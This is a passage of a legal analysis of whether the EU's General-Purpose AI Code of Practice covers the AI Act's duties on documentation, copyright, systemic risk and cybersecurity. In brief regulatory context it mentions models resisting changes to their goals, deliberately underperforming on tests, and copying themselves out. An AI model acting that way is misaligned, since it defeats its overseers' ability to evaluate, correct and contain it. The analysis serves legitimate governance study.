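Article 53(5) lets the Commission remedy this by adopting delegated acts, which are binding rules that fill in the details of a law, to make such figures comparable and verifiable. The Form's instructions on method apply only until it does so. In 2026 the Commission was still consulting on how to measure AI's energy use, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The Commission told respondents that a comprehensive picture requires data on electricity consumption as well as on computation and hardware. The Form omits electricity consumption for inference.

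The Code thus covers the energy item for training but only partly for inference. The Act made the Commission, not the Code, responsible for setting the missing method.

### Information for companies that build on the model

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that a provider must give to companies building on its model. This information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and size, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and provenance of its training data. The Form marks which answers are for these companies, and signatories must supply those answers without waiting for a request.

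The Form requires less than the annex in two places. One is the number of parameters. The annex requires this number, but the companies receive only one of eight ranges, the highest of which is "more than one trillion". Article 53 protects trade secrets in this setting, so a range is defensible.

The annex also requires a description of the tasks the model is intended to perform, but the Form lets a provider describe either the intended uses or the uses it restricts or prohibits. A provider could therefore tell a medical software company only that it bans weapons design and impersonation, and the company would not learn whether the model was intended to summarise patient records.

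The annex is only a minimum here too. Under Article 53, the information must enable companies to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The Form has no field for limitations, but Measure 1.2 makes up for this by requiring signatories to provide any further information a company needs for such an understanding. They must do so within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, and subject to the protection of trade secrets.

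This measure repeats the Act's standard almost word for word, so a signatory that follows it should meet its duty towards any company that asks for information. But the company has to know what to ask for. A start-up building a legal assistant in Latvian might not think to request test results for that language, and so might never find out that the model is poor at it. A field for known limitations would have suited the duty better.

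### The copyright policy

The opt-outs that a provider's copyright policy must respect come from an exception in EU law. It allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, as long as they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. The Copyright chapter, in the text that the European Commission published, has five measures:

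- Measure 1.1: write the policy in a single document, keep it up to date, carry it out and make someone in the company responsible for it.
- Measure 1.2: when crawling the web, do not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and exclude websites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
- Measure 1.3: when crawling the web, obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone, and respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs.
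- Measure 1.4: take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from unlawfully reproducing its training content, and prohibit users from infringing copyright. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation is enough.
- Measure 1.5: name a contact for rightsholders and deal with their complaints.

The list includes the two things Article 53 mentions, the policy and the opt-outs, as well as outputs and complaints.

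The copyright chapter is weakest on data that someone else collected. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply only if the signatory crawls the web or has others crawl it on its behalf. If a company downloads a ready-made collection of web pages, neither measure applies, even if the people who compiled it ignored every opt-out. Copyright law still covers such content, according to the chapter, but the chapter includes no steps for checking where the content came from.

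During the drafting, COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, called the third draft's focus on crawled data "a rather curious limitation" in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025). Lawyers at William Fry found that the final text still lacked safeguards for data from third parties, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

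Measure 1.1 partly covers the Act's copyright duty by requiring signatories to carry out a policy for complying with copyright law in general. The Form also has a question about how a provider obtained the rights to third-party data, but only the authorities can see the reply. A company that used a third party's dataset without any checks would probably breach Measure 1.1. But neither the company nor the AI Office can tell from the Code how much checking is enough, and the Act's duty applies to all training data, regardless of how the company got it.

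The rule on pirate sites has a similar gap. In *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, the Swedish rights alliance Rättighetsalliansen objected that companies could scrape any pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised as one. It added that there are many such sites and that court cases take a long time. The final version still depends on official recognition at the time of crawling, partly because a crawler visits millions of sites and needs a list it can apply automatically. But a company could knowingly crawl an unrecognised site full of pirated books without breaching that part of Measure 1.2, provided it bypassed no technical barrier.

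Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs in its copyright duty, but Measure 1.3 makes a firm commitment only on robots.txt. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* notes that robots.txt is the most common opt-out tool, but that several others are in use and there is no unified standard. Robots.txt also applies to whole pages or websites, which leaves out many rightsholders. A photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's website does not control that site's robots.txt. She could put an opt-out in the image file, but signatories must respect it only if a standards organisation has adopted its format, or if the format is state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in an EU-level process.

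That process had produced no agreed list by the time the Commission and the Board approved the Code. The Commission opened a consultation on the matter only in December 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). Until there was a list, a signatory could ignore a valid opt-out in a less common format and argue that it had complied with Measure 1.3, although Article 53 contains no exception for such formats. The Code and the Act therefore differ on the central point of the copyright duty, and again only the general promise in Measure 1.1 links them.

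Another weakness of the complaints procedure is that it has no fixed deadline. Signatories must act on complaints "within a reasonable time", while a company building on the model can normally expect an answer within 14 days. Signatories also do not have to publish their copyright policy, or even a summary of it, so a rightsholder may struggle to show that a company has broken it. But Article 53 requires neither a complaints procedure nor a public policy, so these weaknesses are not gaps in the Code's coverage.

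### The summary of training content

Under Article 56(2), a code should cover the level of detail in the public summary of training data, but providers must write the summary on the AI Office's template. The Office decided early that the template would set the level of detail. It consulted on the template and the Code together from July to September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. On 17 January 2025 it presented its approach to the working group drafting the Code's copyright rules. The slides, *Template for summary of training data* (European AI Office, 2025), cite a recital under which the summary should be comprehensive in scope "rather than technically detailed".

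The Copyright chapter describes its commitments as complementary to the duty to publish a summary of training content, and refers to the AI Office's template for that summary. The Transparency chapter notes that some of the information in its Model Documentation Form may also be needed for the summary. The Form uses the template's categories of data, such as web-crawled and synthetic data.

Neither Digital Policy Alert nor CADE reports that the Commission explained this in its Opinion. The Commission most likely read the Code together with the template, which came out eight days before the finding. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the template has "important legal value" because every provider must use it.

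But the Code alone does not cover this duty. A provider could keep all the Code's commitments and still breach the Act by publishing no summary. Signing also brings no benefit on this duty, because signatories and non-signatories must fill in the same template. The Commission could have avoided the problem by finding that the Code covered points (a) to (c) and that the template dealt with point (d).

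### The rightsholders' objection

On 30 July 2025, two days before the finding, 40 organisations representing authors, musicians, journalists, film producers, publishers and others rejected the Code, the template and the Commission's guidelines. In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), they called the result "a missed opportunity" and accused the Commission of largely ignoring their feedback, to the sole benefit of AI companies. They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package, and the European Parliament and the member states to challenge it.

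The Commission does not seem to have published a reply. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen had already called the template "another important step towards trustworthy and transparent AI" when it came out, in an announcement reposted in IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025). The Commission and the Board then approved the Code without changes.

The coalition complained that the measures and the template were too weak to help rightsholders enforce their rights, which the Act's recitals give as a purpose of these duties. It did not complain that the Code left out a duty. Under Article 56(6), a missing duty is close to decisive, but a weak measure counts against a code only if a company could follow it and still breach the Act. The coalition could therefore be right that the Code does little for its members, and the Commission could still be right that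 the Code is adequate, since the Act does not guarantee that authors will be paid.

The criticism of the template is harder to assess. The coalition denied that the template would deliver "sufficient" transparency about most of the protected works used in training. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) quotes the Commission's more modest aim of "a common minimal baseline". The recital on technical detail supports the Commission, since a summary cannot be expected to list every work. But under the same recital, the summary is also meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights, and a novelist could not learn from a list of broad categories whether a company had used her books.

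Article 56(6) did not require anyone to assess the template, but the Commission's conclusion on Article 53(1)(d) depends on it. If the template requires too little, that part of the finding fails.

The coalition's statement was too general about the Code to show that a signatory could keep its commitments and still breach Article 53. The copyright chapter is better evidence of this, especially its narrow rule on opt-outs and its lack of steps for checking data from third parties. The Code still has a measure for the copyright duty despite these gaps, so the Commission had discretion to find the Code adequate. The finding would have been more convincing if the Commission had explained how Measure 1.1 fills the gaps.

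## Does the Code cover the systemic-risk duties of Article 55?

The Safety and Security chapter has commitments for all four duties in Article 55, and most are more specific than the Act. It falls short of the Act in two places. It exempts some models from its security commitment, and it lets companies scale back adversarial testing. The Code also lets each company set its own limit for acceptable risk. This matters more in practice, but it is harder to call a gap because Article 55 sets no limit either.

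The chapter contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments and fills 40 pages in the European Commission's published version. The table matches these commitments with the duties in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the legal text.

| Duty in Article 55(1) | Matching commitments | What the Code fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Model evaluation | 3 and Appendix 3; 7 and 10 for documentation | Quality standards for tests; outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Which tests to run |
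| (b) Assessing and mitigating systemic risk | 1 to 5, 7, 8 and 10 | Four risks to assess for every model; no release while risk is unacceptable | Risk tiers, safety margins and most mitigations |
| (c) Serious-incident reporting | 9 | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report | Whether its model probably contributed to the harm |
| (d) Cybersecurity | 6 and Appendix 4 | Protection against insiders and capable non-state attackers | Whether to expect stronger attackers, such as states |

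Commitment 8 has no direct counterpart in the Act. It requires companies to say who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the company. A company can meet the main part of it by assigning oversight of the risk to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products.

### The risks a provider must assess

Article 56(2)(c) calls for a list of systemic risks, which Recital 116 describes as a "risk taxonomy". The chapter's first appendix provides one, covering their types, nature and sources.

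The appendix names five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It describes the nature of these risks by repeating the three elements of the Act's definition: a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The appendix then lists 37 possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning, and ten are tendencies, such as resisting changes to the model's goals. The other thirteen concern the model's setting, including how many users the model has and how easily someone could steal it.

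From this taxonomy the experts drew four "specified" risks, which signatories must identify as systemic for every model the chapter covers:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes such weapons much easier to obtain or use, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
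- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Together, the taxonomy and the list meet the aim in Article 56(2)(c) about as fully as a code could.

The Code is less prescriptive about fundamental rights than about the four specified risks. A company must consider risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy when it draws up its own list, but it can then conclude that a particular risk is not systemic and take it no further. If it finds that the risk is systemic, it may use criteria other than measurable tiers to judge acceptability, but only if tiers do not suit the risk. It does not have that option for the four specified risks.

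Suppose a model gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign-sounding names, and thousands of employers use it. Its developer could reason that older and weaker models had the same bias, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports that reasoning, and so did the experts who wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter. They urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, in a statement published with the chapter and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

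The same definition names fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, so a company can't dismiss the whole category. The Code also requires the company to identify the systemic risks that stem from its model, not just those it believes are systemic. A company that overlooked a real one would breach the Code as well as the Act. The Code therefore still covers these risks, although its lighter treatment makes a breach harder to prove. The AI Office receives a description of how the company chose its risks, but the company need not test the model for a risk it has ruled out.

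### How one risk passes through the process

A company starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, its policy for managing systemic risk. The Framework sets out risk tiers, which are levels of capability that signal more danger, and the protections the company would need at each tier. It also estimates when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must approve the Framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

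METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the chapter. Under this sample policy for an imaginary developer, a model reaches the tier for cyber offence if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

Because the Code already classifies cyber offence as a systemic risk, a company that adopted this tier would go straight to writing scenarios. In one, a criminal group with little expertise might use the model to find flaws in hospital software and write ransomware.

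The company next analyses the scenario by gathering outside information, such as records of past attacks, and running its evaluations. It then works out how the scenario could unfold and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must draw out the model's full ability, at least as well as the criminals in the scenario could, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Suppose they find that the model reaches 50% reliability on five-hour challenges.

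The company then compares this result with its tier, applying a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model and users may find ways to improve it. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size. If the company treats the tier as reached at half its nominal level, the threshold is four hours and the model exceeds it. If it uses 80%, the threshold is 6.4 hours and the model falls below it. Two companies with the same tier and the same test result could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

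If the model has reached the tier, METR's example requires the company to have protections in place before outside users get access. The company checks the identity of anyone who wants the advanced hacking capabilities, monitors for criminal use, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and filters its inputs and outputs. It then assesses the risk again. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

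By the time of release, the AI Office must receive a Model Report. It contains:

- the company's detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a description of the safety and security measures, including the limitations of the safety measures.

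A company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office has an interim report and considers the company to be acting in good faith. The release does not require the Office's approval. The company must update the report if something undermines its justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

The Code requires a full assessment before release, but during development it requires only lighter tests, possibly automated, at trigger points that the company chooses. Article 55 also covers risks from development, so the chapter is thin here. The rule against proceeding with unacceptable risk applies during development too, but a company can follow it only if its lighter tests detect the danger.

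### Are the measures proportionate?

The Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, in line with Article 56(2)(d), but a single word such as "moderate" can be enough. That satisfies the text of the Act but doesn't give the AI Office a way to compare companies. The Code is more concrete about the value chain, which Article 56(2)(d) also mentions. Testers must give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products, and after release the company must keep gathering information about the model's capabilities and effects. Small companies may put less detail in their Model Reports.

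Whether the chapter is proportionate also depends on who has to follow it. Its drafters said in their statement that they assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The policy think tank interface estimated in July 2025 that the Act's computing threshold already captured about 33 models. One company can have several models, so the two figures don't directly conflict. But the drafters cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years, and they asked the Commission to update the threshold or let providers contest it quickly. Board committees and month-long evaluations are reasonable for Google but would be a heavy burden on a firm of 60 people whose model had crossed the threshold while remaining well behind the frontier.

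### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 requires a company's risk tiers for the four specified risks to refer to the model's capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company chooses the level. METR points out that the Code does not prescribe the tiers in its example. Another company could set the threshold for cyber offence at challenges that take an expert 40 hours, and so release a far more capable model without the extra protections.

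This looks like the invented clause on testing, which let each company decide what was state of the art, but here the Code does not weaken a limit in the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without saying how much risk may remain. The Code also adds a rule that a company may not proceed while the risk is unacceptable.

The Code also limits the company's choice of tiers. They must be "appropriate", which the chapter's glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and the company must explain why they keep risk acceptable. A tier so high that no dangerous model would reach it would breach the Code. The Commission could therefore defensibly find that the Code covers the duty. But in a less extreme case, the AI Office would have to show that a tier was too lax with almost nothing in the text to measure it against.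 It could hardly prove from the Code alone that a tier should be set at eight hours rather than 40.

There were good reasons not to write numbers into the Code. METR warns that the protections in its own example may be insufficient for their tiers, and a threshold fixed in July 2025 could have been outdated before the first review. The experts' statement refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in general terms, without defending this choice specifically. It recommends regular reviews, for instance every two years, with AI Office guidance in between. CADE's summary of the Opinion does not mention who should set the tiers.

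The Code takes a middle way on security. Appendix 4 lists specific security measures but lets a company replace one if the alternative achieves the same objective. The experts could have handled risk tiers in the same way, by listing defaults and requiring companies to justify any departure from them. This would have given the AI Office a starting point while leaving companies free to choose other tiers.

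When a model passes the highest tier, the company must also add a new tier above it. This keeps the company planning ahead, but the company sets the next limit just when a valuable new model is ready for sale. The main safeguard is that the company must record how and why it changed its Framework, and the AI Office sees the record.

### Model evaluation

The Code is much stricter on evaluation than the invented clause. Tests must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. The company's own opinion is not enough to show that its tests meet this standard. A test in which two employees spend an afternoon trying a page of hostile prompts would fail several of the Code's requirements. Results must be valid and reproducible, and the team needs relevant expertise, such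 as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

Article 55 also requires "standardised protocols", but the Code names none. There was no harmonised standard to refer to in 2025, so the experts could only describe the qualities of a good test.

The mismatch on adversarial testing would have been easier to avoid. Article 55 requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to conduct and document such testing. Digital Policy Alert's entry on the Commission's finding lists red-teaming and adversarial testing among the Code's evaluations, but Measure 3.2 gives them only as examples of methods a company might use. Appendix 3.3 does require a company to test its protections against attack, but how thoroughly depends on how far it relies on those protections to call the risk acceptable. A company that considers its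 model too weak to be dangerous even without protections may do very little of this testing. The gap is still narrow, because the company must try to draw out of the model everything a malicious user could, which is close to adversarial testing. The Code could have closed the gap with one sentence making adversarial testing compulsory for every model.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. The first applies to a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then explain this in the Model Report and account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

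Companies could use this exception often if evaluators are scarce, and the Code's conditions limit who qualifies. An evaluator must be skilled in both testing and the risk in question, have good information security and not depend financially on the company. A small laboratory that gets most of its income from one AI developer would probably not qualify.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must know of no other reason to expect materially more risk. The choice of reference model is more questionable. A model that has been through the Code's full assessment qualifies. So does any model released before the chapter came out, if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider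 its risks unacceptable. An older model that no outsider ever tested could therefore excuse a newer one from outside testing.

Neither exception clearly leaves a duty uncovered, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators and this commitment may well go beyond it.

The Code also provides for outside scrutiny after release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless it counts as a "similarly safe or safer" model under the Code. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This scrutiny is probably as useful as the testing before release for finding out whether a company's own tests missed something.

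### Serious incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
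| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then updates its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the causes and any corrective measures, as Article 55 requires. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission linked this part of the Code to Article 55(1)(c), and this is the closest match in the chapter.

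The Code leaves some doubt about what triggers a report. A company can't wait for proof, because a reasonably likely suspicion that its model helped cause the harm is enough. But the Code also covers indirect causes and doesn't say how remote they can be. If criminals shut down a port with software that a model partly wrote, the developer may never learn of the connection, or may decide that its model's share was too small. It is also unclear what counts as "irreversible". A power cut that engineers repair the same day might not meet the two-day rule, although any serious injury it caused would still fall under the 15-day rule. These uncertainties give companies some leeway, though much of it reflects the difficulty of the subject, since the Act itself doesn't say how to trace harm back to a model.

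### Cybersecurity

Commitment 6 requires a company to state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must at least include insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out, and outside groups that are not states. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start with no access to the company. The company needs to prepare for a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack.

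Appendix 4 contains the most detailed requirements in the Code, including a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, strong encryption, background checks on staff with access, and a review at least every six months of who has that access. For companies within its scope, the commitment sets out specific measures for meeting the Act's requirement of an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

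A model is exempt from the whole commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reason is that a thief has little to gain from stealing something worse than a free alternative. But Article 55(1)(d) applies to every model with systemic risk, with no such exemption.

An attacker could also tamper with a model instead of stealing it. If banks used the model to screen payments, tampering would be just as harmful even if a better model were freely available. Appendix 4 has measures against sabotage, but an exempt provider does not have to take them. It could keep all its commitments under the Code and still breach the Act by leaving its model open to tampering. On the reading of "cover" that best fits the 2024 text, this is a gap, and it grows as freely available models improve. The Commission could have addressed it by stating in its Opinion that exempt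 models still need adequate protection, or the experts could have limited the exemption to measures against theft.

### What the public can see

The AI Office receives far more information than anyone else. Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken its protections. It need not publish a report on a similarly safe or safer model.

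The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the company decides first. The company could argue that publication would add nothing because the AI Office already has the full report. The argument for publication is at least as good, because outside researchers can find errors in a company's reasoning only if they can read it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework went further than the Code in one respect. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it commits the company to publishing the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deployment with each major release. The framework allows redactions but has no general condition that publication be necessary.

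Article 55 requires reports to authorities, not the public, so limited publication does not reduce the Code's coverage. But limited publication makes the Code depend more on the AI Office, which must find the weak tiers and thin safety margins largely by itself.

### How company practice compares

At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks for their most advanced models by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The update does not assess these frameworks against the Code, but two of its findings are relevant to the chapter.

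Many frameworks did not explicitly connect a model's capabilities to the real-world harm they could cause. The Code requires signatories to make that connection by modelling how each risk could materialise and justifying their risk tiers, so a company that only renamed its existing policy could fall short. The update also cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did worst on securing model weights. Commitment 6 addresses this weakness, which makes its exemption harder to defend.

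The Commission found the Code's commitments adequate while some of the methods they require were still immature, and before companies had agreed on how to carry out some of them. The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation as well as hacking, but it is much easier to time an expert on a hacking challenge than to measure how far a model could distort an election. The manipulation section of METR's example begins with a note that developers should define a measurable tier. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, after the Code was in use, a taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios and whether to combine companies' forecasts of future capabilities.

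## What does the finding, and the Board's endorsement, mean in law?

The finding of 1 August 2025 made the Code a recognised way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. It did not make the Code binding, and signing the Code does not prove compliance. Because the Code has gaps, a company could keep every commitment, leave an exempt model open to tampering, and then cite the finding in its defence.

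### Three acts that lawyers often confuse

Article 56 allows the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity through an implementing act, which is separate from what happened on 1 August. Some law firms mistakenly used these terms for the events of that day. Baker McKenzie wrote in *General-purpose AI obligations* (2025) that the Commission had confirmed the Code's "formal approval", and Latham & Watkins wrote in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code had "general validity" through its endorsement.

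| Act | Who adopts it | Procedure | Whom it binds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy finding | The Commission, of which the AI Office is part | Assessment under Article 56(6), with no set form | Nobody | Issued as an Opinion on 1 August 2025 |
| Board's endorsement | The AI Board | The Board's own rules of procedure | Nobody | Issued as a separate assessment |
| Approval by implementing act | The Commission, after a committee of member states votes | Examination procedure under Article 98(2) | Legally binding, but the Act does not define "general validity" | Apparently never used; the power ended on 27 July 2026 |

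The 2024 text of Article 56(6) said that the Commission "may" approve a code in this way (European Union, 2024). National governments would have had more control over that decision than they had through the Board. The Board needs only a simple majority, but in the examination procedure the governments' representatives vote by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 member states with 65% of the EU's population. If such a majority opposes a draft, the Commission may not adopt it, although it can amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee.

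The Commission does not appear to have adopted an implementing act for the Code. Its page on the Code mentions the confirmation of adequacy but no such act.

It is unclear what general validity would have changed. The text of the Act makes it unlikely that the Code would have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had not signed it. According to the European Union's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, providers should be able to use alternative means if they "choose not to rely" on codes or standards, and the recital makes no exception for codes with general validity. Approval might only have secured the Code's status in every member state, leaving companies free to demonstrate compliance in other ways.

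### What signatories gain

Signatories have less to prove, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let them rely on the Code. If the AI Office asks about risk management, a company without a code to rely on must argue that its method is good enough and then show that it follows that method. The adequacy finding largely spares signatories the first step, but they must still show that they do what they promised.

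This is weaker than the presumption attached to harmonised standards, under which a company that follows a standard counts as compliant unless an authority shows otherwise. A company that follows the Code has only offered evidence that it complies. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* similarly warns companies that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

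The more tangible benefits come from the Commission's enforcement policy. On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the finding, the Commission promised in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. It also said that it may treat commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine.

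Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, so even a small reduction could exceed the cost of following the Code. But the Commission has not said how large a reduction would be, and the word "may" means it does not have to give one.

Signatories also received some tolerance in the first year. In its Q&A on the final Code, the Commission promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they did not carry out all of them immediately. In its FAQ on signing, it said only that the AI Office would not "necessarily" treat them that way. The difference had little practical effect, because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026.

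### Does "approved" mean "adequate"?

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act describe codes of practice in two different ways. They first let providers rely on "codes of practice within the meaning of Article 56". They then require providers that neither adhere to an "approved" code nor comply with a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Article 89, on monitoring, also refers to "approved codes of practice", but the Act does not define "approved".

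If "approved" means approved by implementing act, Mistral AI, which signed the whole Code, could rely on the Code under the opening sentence. But Mistral would not be adhering to an approved code, so under the closing sentence it would also have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. The two rules can be reconciled if Mistral presents the Code as its alternative means and the Commission assesses it. But that would put Mistral in much the same legal position as a company with its own policy, and the adequacy finding would be little more than a favourable opinion.

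The wording of Article 56(6) gives this reading reasonable support. It uses "approve" only for the implementing act and "assess" for the work of the AI Office and the Board, and lawyers usually assume that different words in one paragraph mean different things. The Commission once seemed to share this view. In questions and answers from the drafting period, it said that adherence would become a means of demonstrating compliance if an implementing act approved the Code.

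The case for treating an adequate code as an approved one rests more on how the system is meant to work. If approval required an implementing act, the main benefit of signing would have depended on a step the Commission never had to take. The Act also required an assessment of every code, which would be odd if the result had almost no legal consequence.

Under the EU's general data protection law, a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct, and the Commission may later give the approved code general validity through an implementing act. If the AI Act follows the same pattern, the adequacy finding is the approval, and general validity is an optional further step. The comparison is imperfect, because Article 56(6) of the AI Act had the Commission both "approve" a code and give it "general validity" through the implementing act.

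By July 2025, the Commission had settled on this second reading. In the guidelines, it states that providers can demonstrate compliance through a code "assessed as adequate by the AI Office and the Board". It mentions approval by implementing act separately, as something it "may also" do. It takes the same position in its Q&A on the final Code and its FAQ on signing. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, could still disagree, but the Commission's reading is the better one because it gives the opening sentence of both articles a clear purpose.

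### How the Digital Omnibus changed Article 56

The Commission proposed to amend the Act on 19 November 2025, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The proposal led to the first formal set of amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The final text of the European Union's Digital Omnibus made the Commission alone responsible for assessing codes, although the Board keeps a role in monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives. The text also removed the power to approve a code by implementing act.

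According to Recital 41 of the amending law, the legislators saw no strict need for implementing acts to approve codes, because codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. The recital adds that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. This supports the Commission's answer to the question about "approved" codes.

The legislators nevertheless left the word "approved" in Articles 53, 55 and 89. If it still referred to an implementing act, no code could qualify, and the word would serve no purpose. The recital also cites Article 54(2) as a basis for relying on codes, almost certainly by mistake, because that paragraph concerns the representatives that non-EU providers must appoint. The legislators must have meant Article 55(2). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the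 Act for practitioners, accordingly has a note pointing to recital 41 beside Article 54(2).

A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording. Recital 41 is weaker evidence of what "approved" meant before July 2026, since the legislators wrote it two years after the original text. That is unlikely to matter much, because the amendment took effect six days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

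The change also limits what the Commission can do about companies that refuse to sign. It can no longer give a code general validity, whatever that would have meant for them, or otherwise increase the code's legal force. Under Article 56(9), it can still replace an inadequate code with binding common rules. The Commission says in its guidelines that it could also adopt common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver suitable harmonised standards in time.

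### What the Board's endorsement adds

The Act gave the Board no express veto over the Code, and because the Board agreed, its ability to block the Code in practice was never tested. The endorsement's value is mainly political. Because the Board published its view on behalf of the member states, a government would find it harder to argue later that the Commission imposed the Code against their wishes. Governments can still criticise the Code or press for a stricter one.

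The Commission has exclusive competence to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so the Board's endorsement is hardly needed to keep national authorities from applying the duties differently. A Spanish regulator cannot fine a signatory under Article 55, whatever it thinks of the Code. The endorsement may be more useful when national authorities supervise products built on these models. An authority checking a hospital's triage software, for example, might more readily accept model documentation that follows the Code.

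Neither the Board's assessment nor the Commission's Opinion binds a court. In a copyright lawsuit, for example, a court might look at the Code as evidence of what a careful developer does, but it would still have to apply copyright law.

Opponents of the Code would find it difficult to challenge the finding directly in court. The EU treaties exclude opinions from the acts that the Court of Justice can annul. The Court considers what an act does as well as its title, so a rightsholders' group could argue that this Opinion has legal effects because it allows companies to rely on the Code. That argument is plausible if "approved" means "assessed as adequate". But the group would also have to show that the Opinion directly affected its own legal position, and would normally have had only about two months to sue. A national court that needed to know whether the Opinion was valid could still refer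 the question to the Court of Justice.

The Board has a weaker role in any later assessment of a code. The Commission does not have to follow the Board's opinion, but it must take "utmost account" of it, so it should have good reasons for departing from it. Article 56(6) also no longer guarantees that the public will see the Board's view, because only the Commission now has a duty to publish.

### Can the Commission still act against a signatory?

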